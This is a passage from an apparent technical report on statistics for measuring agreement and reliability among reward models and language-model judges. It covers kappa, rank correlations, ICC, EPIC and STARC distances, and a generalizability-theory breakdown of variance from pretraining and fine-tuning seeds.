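The judge's weakness came partly from ties, since it used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time. Reward models should have less of this problem because they output continuous scores and rarely tie. Judges other than GPT-5 also show a gap between overall and within-prompt correlation. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found it for all five judges tested, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts) to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 0.23).

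Adjusting the scale afterwards does not help selection. When Landesberg recalibrated the judges' scores with functions that never reverse the order of two scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from selection hardly changed.

The results also depend on the choice of test answers. Each prompt in the dataset also came with a deliberately bad answer, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 67.6% to 88.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Centring cannot make up for a test set that is too easy, so an agreement study needs test answers like those the reward model will have to choose between.

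However, a developer who filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring answers needs the differences between prompts, because the filter compares answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered 1,512 answers to 378 prompts this way, keeping the top 30% by score. Human annotators had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting by raw scores from six reward models gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring the scores did not change the order of answers to any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered their average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

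Three of the six reward models were trained only on preference pairs. Their offsets evidently carried some information about quality, although the loss does not require it. The network computes all its scores from features of the text, so what it learned about good answers on some prompts probably affects its scores on others. Centring is appropriate for studying best-of-n selection, where offsets have no effect, but not for studying filtering across prompts.

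### Agreement on choices

The next example has four prompts with three answers each. In this case the offsets hide agreement instead of exaggerating it.

| Prompt | Model 1: A, B, C | Model 2: A, B, C | Model 1, centred | Model 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 5, 2 | 7, 5, −3 | 3, 0, −3 | 4, 2, −6 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 0 | 10, 8, 0 | 1, 2, −3 | 4, 2, −6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 7 | −3, 11, 7 | −2, −1, 3 | −8, 6, 2 |
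| 4 | 9, 11, 4 | −10, 0, −8 | 1, 3, −4 | −4, 6, −2 |

The correlation of the raw scores is −0.04, and the correlation of the centred scores is 0.67.

Percent agreement is the share of pairs of answers that the two models put in the same order:

agreement = (pairs whose margins have the same sign in both models) / (all pairs).

The table contains 12 pairs, three per prompt, and the models agree on 9 of them, or 75%. This number is easy to understand and needs no centring or rescaling. It does not depend on the size of the margins, so a reversal between two nearly equal answers counts as much as a reversal between a good answer and a terrible one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retrained copies of a reward model with the same configuration agreed on 81% to 85% of pairs.

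Two models that choose at random would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two models chose independently but kept their overall rates of choosing each label. For pairs of answers, the labels are "first answer better" and "second answer better". With each pair in alphabetical order, model 1 prefers the first answer in 7 of the 12 pairs and model 2 in 8. Expected agreement is therefore (7/12 × 8/12) + (5/12 × 4/12) = 0.53, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47.

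The order in which a pair's answers are listed affects kappa, even though a reward model scores each answer separately. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, originally listed the correct answer first in every pair. Because the correct label never varies, the expected agreement p_e equals the observed agreement p_o, and the kappa between any model and the labels is 0, however accurate the model is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomized the order before testing language models as judges on this benchmark. Their best judge matched the labels on 95.6% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.90, and their worst matched 82.9%, with a kappa of 0.62.

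With the order randomized, p_e is close to 0.5 and kappa is close to 2 × agreement − 1, so kappa adds little to percent agreement for reward models. It is more useful when there are three or more labels, or when one label is much more common than the others. The conventional cut-offs for kappa were developed for human raters and are not a standard for reward models.

Percent agreement and kappa should also come from the same comparisons. On MT-Bench, a benchmark where people can call a tie, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels gives a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa probably includes them.

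Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two models and works with labels, ranks or scores. It also allows for missing values, for example when one model could not process some long answers. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average difference between values that different models gave the same item, and D_e is the average difference between any two values in the whole dataset. For labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the small table, D_o is 3/12 = 0.25. The 24 labels consist of 15 "first" and 9 "second", so D_e is (2 × 15 × 9) / (24 × 23) = 0.49, and alpha is also 0.49. With scores, the usual difference is the squared distance between two values, which gives an alpha of 0.57 for the centred scores. Applied to raw scores, alpha would count the free constants as disagreement.

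For best-of-n, only the winner matters. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give their highest score to the same answer. In the small table it is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Chance agreement is 1/n, here 33%, so a chance-corrected version is

(top-1 agreement − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

Top-1 agreement falls as n grows, even if the models stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. Their largest reward models, when built from different pretraining seeds, picked the same summary 78% of the time with n = 2 and 26% with n = 64. The chance-corrected figures also fall, from 0.56 to 0.25, because more answers could rank first, so results with different values of n are not directly comparable. Top-1 agreement also doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. Two models may pick different answers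 that both models score highly, or one model's top choice may be the other's lowest-scoring answer.

### Agreement on rankings and scores

If the whole order matters, rank correlations are a better fit. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank. When there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an answer. Kendall's correlation instead counts pairs. With C pairs in the same order in both models and D pairs in opposite orders,

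τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

if there are no ties. A common version for data with ties, tau-b, divides C − D by √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)], where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in each model.

The researcher should compute the Spearman or Kendall correlation separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. In the small table, the models rank the answers to prompt 1 identically and swap two neighboring answers on each of the other prompts. The average Spearman correlation is 0.63 and the average Kendall correlation is 0.50. Without ties, and with the same number of answers per prompt, average Kendall equals 2 × agreement − 1, so it is percent agreement on another scale. Spearman gives extra weight to answers that move several places. Both statistics ignore the size of the margin between scores, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 10. With few answers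 per prompt, each prompt's correlation can take only a few values. For three untied answers, Spearman can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

Spearman and Kendall correlations can also compare rankings of whole language models instead of individual answers. Frick and colleagues used them to compare two rankings of 20 language models, one based on a reward model's scores and the other on people's votes. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in such a ranking, so two reward models could rank the 20 language models almost identically and still choose different answers to many prompts.

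The correlation of the centred scores, 0.67 in the small table, depends on the size of the margins. If every prompt has the same number of answers, it equals the correlation of the margins, with each pair counted in both directions. Large margins have the most influence, so a few answers that both models score very low can raise the correlation considerably. Correlation does not depend on scale, so two models can have a correlation of 1 even if one spreads its scores twice as widely as the other.

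The intraclass correlation (ICC) is sensitive to scale. It estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between answers that the models share. Suppose k models score n answers. A standard analysis of variance gives three mean squares. MS_A measures differences between the answers' average scores, MS_M measures differences between the models' average scores, and MS_E measures what remains. For the reliability of a single model's scores, the consistency form is

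ICC(consistency) = (MS_A − MS_E) / [MS_A + (k − 1)MS_E],

and the absolute-agreement form adds a term for differences between the models' averages:

ICC(absolute) = (MS_A − MS_E) / [MS_A + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_M − MS_E)].

If one model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 4, 5 and 6, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.18. For answers to a single prompt, the difference of 3 could be just the free constant, so absolute agreement would be lower because of a difference that has no effect on any choice. Absolute agreement makes sense only when the raw level of the score matters, for example if a developer plans to retrain a reward model and keep the same cut-off.

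With two models, the consistency form is twice the covariance of their scores divided by the sum of their variances. For the centred scores in the small table, this gives 0.55. That is below the correlation of 0.67 because model 2's scores are spread almost twice as widely as model 1's. Halving model 2's scores would raise the statistic to 0.67. The difference in spread does not affect best-of-n, but it matters for reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty β.

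An ICC is also higher when the test answers differ greatly in quality, because this makes MS_A large, even if the models' errors are no smaller. Papers should state what they treat as the items and the raters, because "ICC" can refer to several quantities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for instance, use an ICC to measure the share of a single model's score variance that lies between prompts, not agreement between models.

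### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances for comparing reward functions without training a policy on each. Raw numerical distance is unsuitable because it doesn't track how reward functions rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original but leaves the order of all policies unchanged. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

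Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It applies to tasks with many steps, in which the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The calculation first converts each reward function to a standard form:

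R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The distance is then

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2],

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardized reward functions. D runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfectly opposite rewards.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, one can treat the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Nothing follows the answer, so γ is 0, and the standard form reduces to the answer's score minus the average score of answers to that prompt, which is the centred score. EPIC is then a function of the centred correlation, and for the small table it is √[(1 − 0.67) / 2] = 0.41.

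The EPIC distance depends on what you treat as the state. When the reward depends only on the state that results from an action, as in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), EPIC uses the correlation of the raw rewards. In the earlier example of three prompts, where the models disagree on every choice, treating the finished conversation as the resulting state gives a distance of only 0.13. Treating the prompt as the state gives the maximum distance of 1.

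Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward is lost by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct. The limit is proportional to a number K, chosen so that no situation is more than K times as common under the optimized policies as in the test data. If optimization makes a certain kind of answer 1,000 times as common as it was in the test set, K must be at least 1,000. The limit may then be too loose to be useful, so a low distance on ordinary answers is weak evidence of agreement on heavily optimized ones.

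*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns of another problem with averaging over arbitrary states and actions, which is that it requires scores for inputs unlike the training data, where learned rewards are inaccurate. With language models, it is better to average over answers that the policy might plausibly produce.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed partly in response to weaknesses in EPIC. The calculation has three steps:

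1. Convert each reward function R to a standard form c(R), so that reward functions that rank all policies alike differ at most in scale.
2. Divide c(R) by its size, n(c(R)), unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong reward function, whereas EPIC gives neither under their definition of loss. One of their standard forms subtracts the expected reward of a chosen policy starting from the current state, which for single answers again means subtracting an average score for the prompt. With Euclidean length in the last two steps, the distance for the small table is √(2 − 2 × 0.67) = 0.81, exactly twice the EPIC distance.

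Neither distance therefore adds much to the centred correlation for reward models that score single answers. Both are more useful for tasks with many steps, such as browsing the web, where rewards can differ without changing the order of policies and simple centring does not remove all of these differences. Both distances ignore differences in scale.

### Overlap of errors

Accurate models agree partly because they are both right, and kappa does not correct for this. If two models are each 90% accurate and make errors independently, they agree on 82% of pairs, and their kappa is 0.64 when the order of responses within each pair is randomized.

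Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap beyond what accuracy explains. Their statistic, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a preference pair, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, computed from their margins with the Bradley-Terry formula. Then c_obs is the average of p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) over all pairs. The expected agreement c_exp is the same expression evaluated at each model's average probability over all pairs. With more than two options, c_exp also spreads the probability of a wrong choice evenly over the wrong options.

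If the researcher replaces each probability with 1 or 0 according to the model's choice, CAPA for pairs becomes an older measure called error consistency. The two reward models of Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 78.8% of comparisons, whereas independent errors would have produced 56.6% agreement. Their error consistency is therefore about (0.788 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) = 0.51, if the reported figures describe the same comparisons.

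The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can mislead when comparing retrained models. If two identical reward models give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 in every pair, observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is 0 even though the models always make the same choice. The version that uses the models' choices is safer for measuring whether they choose alike. Both versions also need a label for the correct answer, and one person's choice is a poor substitute when people disagree about a pair.

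### Converting between agreement and correlation

Published studies often report only percent agreement, while an analysis of variance needs correlations. If the margins of two models have a mean of zero and are jointly normal with correlation r, then

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and therefore r = sin[π × (agreement − 1/2)].

The formula follows from geometry. Dividing each margin by its standard deviation doesn't change its sign, so we can write the first margin as U and the second as rU + √(1 − r²)V, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each margin changes sign along a line through the origin, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The models disagree when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges with this angle, which together cover a share arccos(r)/π of all directions. Agreement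 is therefore 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

| Agreement | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of margins | 0 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even models whose margins correlate at 0.95 disagree on one pair in ten. In the small table, the formula converts 75% agreement to a correlation of 0.71, close to the actual 0.67, but 12 pairs are too few to test the formula.

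The conversion suits the n = 2 results of Eisenstein and colleagues fairly well because both answers come from the same policy and their order is arbitrary, so the average margin is zero. The 78% agreement between their largest summarization models from different pretraining seeds corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 if the margins are close to jointly normal.

Preference data often violate the zero-mean assumption because datasets usually list the preferred answer first. Suppose both models' margins average one standard deviation above zero and are otherwise independent. Their correlation is 0, so the formula gives 50% agreement, but the models actually agree on 73% of pairs because both usually favor the preferred answer. Randomizing the order brings the mean to zero and raises the correlation to 0.5, but the formula still gives only 67% because each model's margins are now a mixture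 of two groups, not a normal distribution.

A mixture of easy and hard pairs causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose two models give identical margins with a standard deviation of 5 on the easy half of the pairs, and independent margins with a standard deviation of 1 on the hard half. The large margins dominate the correlation, which is 0.96. The formula predicts 91% agreement, but the models agree on all of the easy pairs and only half of the hard ones, which is 75% overall.

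Ties also make the formula unreliable. The judge that Landesberg studied agreed with the reference scores on 67.6% of untied pairs, which converts to a correlation of 0.53. Counting each tie as half an agreement gives 55.2%, which converts to 0.16. The measured correlation within prompts was 0.27. If the scores are available, computing the correlation directly is better.

### Which statistic to use

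For any statistic, researchers should compute the margin of error by resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg did, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Treating all the answer pairs as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. With more than two models, researchers can average a two-model statistic over all pairs of models, but they should also resample the models if the conclusion is meant to apply to future training runs.

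| Purpose | Statistic | Scores to use |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a retrained model would prefer the same answer of two | Percent agreement | Margins |
| Check whether best-of-n would return the same answer | Top-1 agreement at the n actually used, reported with chance agreement 1/n | Raw scores within each prompt |
| Compare complete rankings of the answers to a prompt | Average Kendall or Spearman correlation | Raw scores within each prompt |
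| Compare reward models for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | ICC (consistency) and the ratio of standard deviations | Centred scores |
| Keep the same score cut-off after retraining | ICC (absolute agreement) | Raw scores |
| Filter answers across many prompts | Overlap of the selected sets | Raw scores |
| Compare several models when some scores are missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Choices or centred scores |
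| Find out whether models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy implies | Error consistency, or CAPA if the probabilities matter | Choices or probabilities, with correct labels |
| Compare rewards for tasks with many steps | STARC or EPIC | Rewards for each step |
| Rank whole language models by average quality | Spearman or Kendall correlation of the two rankings | Each language model's win rate |
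| Turn published agreement into a correlation | Arcsine conversion | Agreement on pairs in arbitrary order, with few ties |

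## Separating learned preference from training noise

If two reward models agree on 78% of pairs, that number alone does not show why they disagree on the other 22%. The models may have started from different language models or seen the preference pairs in a different order. A developer who wants a more repeatable score needs to know which of these matters more. Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores among such sources, then predicts how reliable the scores would be under a different design.

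### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory splits a test score into a true score and a single error term. In their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam replaced the single error term with several, one for each facet and combination of facets. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the book's reasoning that someone who makes a decision from a test score rarely cares about the particular questions or examiner, and would have accepted many other scores in its place. The universe score is the average of all those acceptable scores, and reliability is how accurately one observed score represents it.

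In one example from Shavelson and Webb, twenty survivors of a disaster each spoke to two interviewers, and two raters graded every interview for anxiety. Differences between survivors had a variance component of 1.84. Inconsistency between interviewers about which survivors were more anxious contributed 1.82, the same kind of inconsistency between raters contributed 0.27, and 1.58 remained unexplained. With one interviewer and one rater, reliability is

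1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58) = 0.33.

Using two interviewers and two raters raises reliability to 0.56. Adding a third interviewer would raise it to 0.65, while adding a third rater instead would raise it only to 0.59, because the interviewers were the larger source of error.

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, then uses them to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run.

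Machine learning researchers have started to use the method. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies it to reinforcement-learning agents and separates the effects of the training seed, the map, the combination of the two, and noise in the evaluation. But many scores still come from one training run. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists several methods that use a single run to score training examples, and researchers use such scores to decide which data to delete. There appears to be no published full generalizability study of reward models.

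### A model for one margin

Consider the margin between two answers to one prompt, with the answers in arbitrary order. For pair i, pretraining seed p and fine-tuning seed f, the model is

margin(i, p, f) = T(i) + P(i, p) + F(i, p, f) + E(i, p, f).

T(i) is the repeatable part, the average margin the pair would receive over all the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds the researcher considers acceptable. P(i, p) is the amount by which reward models built on pretraining run p differ from that average on this pair. F(i, p, f) is the further difference due to the fine-tuning seed. E(i, p, f) is the residual, which includes hardware noise. Only a second run with the same seed can separate E from F. Most studies have one run per seed, so from here on F stands for both.

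A general version of the model would also include a term for each reward model's average margin. These terms drop out because the order of the answers is arbitrary, so every reward model's margins average about zero. The remaining disagreement is about particular pairs.

If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the margins:

σ²(total) = σ²(T) + σ²(P) + σ²(F).

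Two reward models built on the same pretraining run have T and P in common, while two models from different runs have only T in common. If all the models spread their margins equally widely, this gives

correlation, same pretraining run = [σ²(T) + σ²(P)] / σ²(total),

correlation, different pretraining runs = σ²(T) / σ²(total).

The correlation between reward models that differ in both pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed is the reliability of a single reward model. Subtracting it from the correlation between models that differ only in fine-tuning seed gives the pretraining seed's share of the variance. The fine-tuning seed's share is 1 minus the correlation between models that differ only in that seed.

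### Estimating the variance components

A researcher who has every model's scores can estimate the components with an analysis of variance. Suppose a study has a pretraining runs and b fine-tuned reward models on each. The analysis produces three mean squares:

- MS(T) measures how much the pairs differ in their average margin over all the models.
- MS(P) measures how much the averages for separate pretraining runs disagree about particular pairs.
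- MS(F) measures how much the models on one pretraining run disagree with one another.

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the usual approach, which is to set each mean square equal to its expected value and solve for the components. For this nested design the solutions are

σ²(F) = MS(F),

σ²(P) = [MS(P) − MS(F)] / b,

σ²(T) = [MS(T) − MS(P)] / (ab).

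The subtractions are necessary because noise from the fine-tuning seeds makes the averages for different pretraining runs differ a little, even if the pretraining seed has no effect. For example, suppose a study with five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning seeds on each has mean squares of 20.16, 0.89 and 0.06. The fine-tuning component is then 0.06, the pretraining component is (0.89 − 0.06) / 5 = 0.17, and the repeatable component is (20.16 − 0.89) / 25 = 0.77.

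An estimate can be negative if MS(P) happens to be smaller than MS(F). Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero. Shavelson and Webb note that this is reasonable but biases the results.

Standard software can also estimate the variance components. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language models that grade language learners' writing, fits them with the R package lme4. On complete data, the results matched the analysis of variance to three decimals. After Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001, which makes the package useful when some of the reward models' scores are missing. With more than two answers per prompt, the researcher should use centred scores instead of margins, because margins from the same prompt overlap.

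### Predicting the reliability of other designs

Suppose a developer averages the scores of several reward models, from a′ pretraining runs with b′ fine-tuning seeds on each. Averaging leaves the repeatable part as it is and shrinks the rest:

reliability = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(P)/a′ + σ²(F)/(a′b′)].

More fine-tuning seeds reduce only the last term. The pretraining term shrinks only if the developer adds pretraining runs.

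When every reward model has its own pretraining run, b′ is 1, and P and F act as a single source of error. The formula then becomes the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be:

reliability of an average of n = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where r is the reliability of a single model. If r is 0.5, two models reach 0.67 and four reach 0.80. Further improvement gets steadily more expensive. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more test items, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

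The Spearman-Brown formula generally fails when there are two or more sources of error. Brennan shows this with data from a California science assessment, in which students worked through five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. The variance component for differences between students was 0.298. The component for students doing well on different tasks was 0.493, the residual was 0.148, and the raters hardly disagreed about which students were better. With five tasks and one rater, reliability was 0.70. Doubling the number of scores should raise it to 0.82 under the formula. Doubling the tasks does this, but adding a second rater raises reliability only to 0.72, because more raters don't average out the differences in which tasks each student does well on.

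The result also depends on which facets the researcher wants to generalize over. If the five science tasks are the only ones that matter, the variation between tasks is no longer an error, and the same scores have a reliability of 0.93 instead of 0.70. Brennan calls such a facet fixed. For reward models, a developer who will always use the same base model can treat the pretraining seed as fixed, which moves σ²(P) from the error to the repeatable part:

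reliability on one fixed base = [σ²(T) + σ²(P)] / [σ²(T) + σ²(P) + σ²(F)/b′].

The number is higher because the claim is narrower, so a paper that reports "the reliability" of a reward model is hard to interpret unless it also states what was allowed to vary.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a G study of reward models. They trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes of Google's T5 language model, using five fine-tuning seeds on each of five pretraining runs. No pretraining run completed a full pass through the text, so each used a different sample of it. Two tasks used preference pairs, one on summaries of Reddit posts and the other on replies from a chat assistant. The third used labels on whether one text supports another, and its models score single summaries for factual consistency.

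The table shows the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, in percent, with the standard deviation between models:

| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| Assistant replies | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.6 |
| Factual consistency | 86.7 ± 0.9 | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The standard deviation of accuracy is never above 1.2 points, so accuracy alone gives a developer little reason to prefer one of the 25 models to another.

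Eisenstein and colleagues also had the reward models rank two answers sampled from a policy. For summaries, two 770-million-parameter reward models ranked the answers the same way 88.6% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 78.0% if they did not. Among the 25 models, 50 pairs share a pretraining run and 250 do not.

The paper does not report variance components. This report calculates the shares below from the paper's agreement rates, using assumptions that the paper did not test. The arcsine conversion, which assumes jointly normal margins, turns agreement rates of 88.6% and 78.0% into correlations of 0.94 and 0.77. Under the model for margins, about 77% of the variance is repeatable, 17% comes from the pretraining seed (0.94 − 0.77), and 6% comes from the fine-tuning seed (1 − 0.94).

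These shares predict what averaging would achieve. Five fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model give

0.77 / (0.77 + 0.17 + 0.06/5) = 0.81,

compared with 0.77 for a single reward model. Five models from five pretraining runs give

0.77 / [0.77 + (0.17 + 0.06)/5] = 0.94.

Applying Spearman-Brown to the five fine-tuning seeds would have given 0.94, which is far too optimistic. Even with unlimited seeds, the average of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model cannot exceed 0.82, while two reward models from two pretraining runs reach 0.87.

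Suppose two teams each average five reward models and use the result to choose between pairs of answers. If each team builds all five from its own single pretrained model, the two averages should agree on about 80% of pairs, barely more than two single reward models would. If each team builds its five from five separate pretraining runs, the averages should agree on about 89%.

The same calculation for both preference tasks and all three sizes gives these results:

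| Task and parameters | Agreement, same run | Agreement, different runs | Repeatable | Pretraining seed | Fine-tuning seed | Reliability, five fine-tunings of one run | Reliability, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 90.4% | 81.1% | 83% | 13% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 88.6% | 78.0% | 77% | 17% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.9% | 78.1% | 77% | 13% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
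| Replies, 220 million | 88.5% | 80.5% | 82% | 12% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Replies, 770 million | 87.4% | 81.0% | 83% | 10% | 8% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Replies, 3 billion | 86.0% | 81.2% | 83% | 7% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The repeatable share hardly improves with model size. The fine-tuning seed's share grows in both tasks, and for assistant replies at 3 billion parameters it exceeds the pretraining seed's share. Separate pretraining runs are still better when averaging five reward models, because each run also has a new fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles also did better with separate pretraining runs.

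In Zhong and colleagues' BERT classifiers, by contrast, the variance from fine-tuning was 2 to 8 times the variance from pretraining. The ratio was higher for larger models, which matches the trend in the table. The test data may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues tested on items similar to the training data, while the reward models judged answers from a policy that had not written the answers in the preference pairs. On less familiar text, a reward model may depend more on what its base model learned in pretraining. This is only a guess, because the tasks and architectures also differ.

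A developer who intends to keep one pretrained model can use the fixed-facet formula. By that formula, a single 770-million-parameter reward model for summaries has a reliability of 0.94, and scores averaged over five fine-tuning seeds have a reliability of 0.99. These figures do not show how the scores would change if the developer moved to a newly pretrained base model.

### Checking the assumptions

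The shares depend on the assumption that the two models' margins are jointly normal. The average scores that Eisenstein and colleagues published allow a partial check. When a reward model picks the higher-scored of two answers, it scores the chosen answer higher on average than a random one. Other reward models usually also score the chosen answer above average, but by less. Even without normality, the ratio of the second model's gain to the first's equals the correlation between their margins, provided that the second model's expected margin is proportional to the first's margin and both margins have the same spread.

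For summaries at 770 million parameters, the chosen summary gained 0.583 points when scored by the model that chose it, 0.543 when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 0.443 when scored by models from different runs. Dividing the second and third gains by the first gives ratios of 0.93 and 0.76, close to the converted correlations of 0.94 and 0.77. Across all six combinations of task and size, the two methods differ by at most about 0.01. This check can detect a bad conversion. In the earlier example with identical margins on easy pairs and unrelated margins on hard ones, the ratio of gains would be 0.83, while 75% agreement converts to 0.71.

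Equal spread is a reasonable approximation for models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports results for three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, each with a different seed. Their accuracies ranged from 74.3% to 74.9%, and their average absolute margins were 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46. Scale differences of that size would add only about 0.2% to the variance, but differences between pretraining runs could be larger.

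The calculation also assumes that the fine-tuning seeds on different pretrained models are unrelated. If Eisenstein and colleagues reused five seeds on every pretrained model, a fifth of the comparisons between pretraining runs would be between models that saw the data in the same order. Even if data order had the same effect on every pretrained model, this would inflate the repeatable share by at most about 1 percentage point for the summaries at 770 million parameters.

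### How much five seeds can show

Shavelson and Webb call estimating variance components the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, because the estimates are unstable at the sample sizes researchers usually have. When a variance is estimated from five independent, normally distributed values (four degrees of freedom), the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. If this interval applied to the pretraining component for summaries at 770 million parameters, and the other two components were exactly right, the pretraining seed's share could be anywhere from 7% to 62%, and the reliability of a single reward model anywhere from 0.86 down to 0.35.

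That worst case would apply if the five pretraining runs differed in only one respect, such as how much weight their reward models give to length. Every pair of answers would then reflect the same five numbers, and testing more pairs would add no information. At the other extreme, each pretraining run could affect every pair of answers independently. The standard formula assumes this and gives (number of pairs − 1) × (number of runs − 1) degrees of freedom. With 1,000 pairs and five runs, that is 3,996, and the interval would extend only about 4% on either side of the estimate.

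Kishore's tutorial used three language models as raters. It estimated the variance in how strict they were on average at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. It estimated the variance in how they ordered the individual responses at 0.154, with an interval from 0.126 to 0.191. The second interval is much narrower and relies on 120 responses, which the method treats as independent evidence.

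Reward models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A preference for longer answers affects many pairs at once, but models are likely to differ in many other ways. The three sizes of T5 offer some evidence, since each size had its own five pretraining runs. Their estimates for the summaries are 13%, 17% and 13%. If each estimate had only four degrees of freedom, three of them would rarely fall so close together. The worst case therefore seems too pessimistic, although the agreement rates alone are not enough to calculate a proper interval.

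A researcher who has the scores of all 25 models can get an interval by resampling whole pretraining runs, each with its five fine-tuned models. *Memory or a Clock?* similarly obtains its intervals from 1,000 resamples of seeds. Resampling only five runs is still crude and tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so additional pretraining runs help more than additional test pairs. Studying more facets at once covers more sources of error but estimates the components less precisely, which Shavelson and Webb describe as a dilemma between bandwidth and fidelity.

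### Language models as raters

Researchers have done more of this work on language models that grade text according to written instructions. Unlike reward models, these raters can score the same text differently when run again, so repeated runs are also a facet.

High agreement between repeated runs of one model is weak evidence that other models would agree, as Kishore's worked example illustrates. In the example, three language models grade 120 written requests with four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. The ratings are simulated, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real language models. When one model repeated its ratings with the same wording, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would regard as excellent. However, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when generalizing to other models and other wordings.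 Five repeated runs raised this to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

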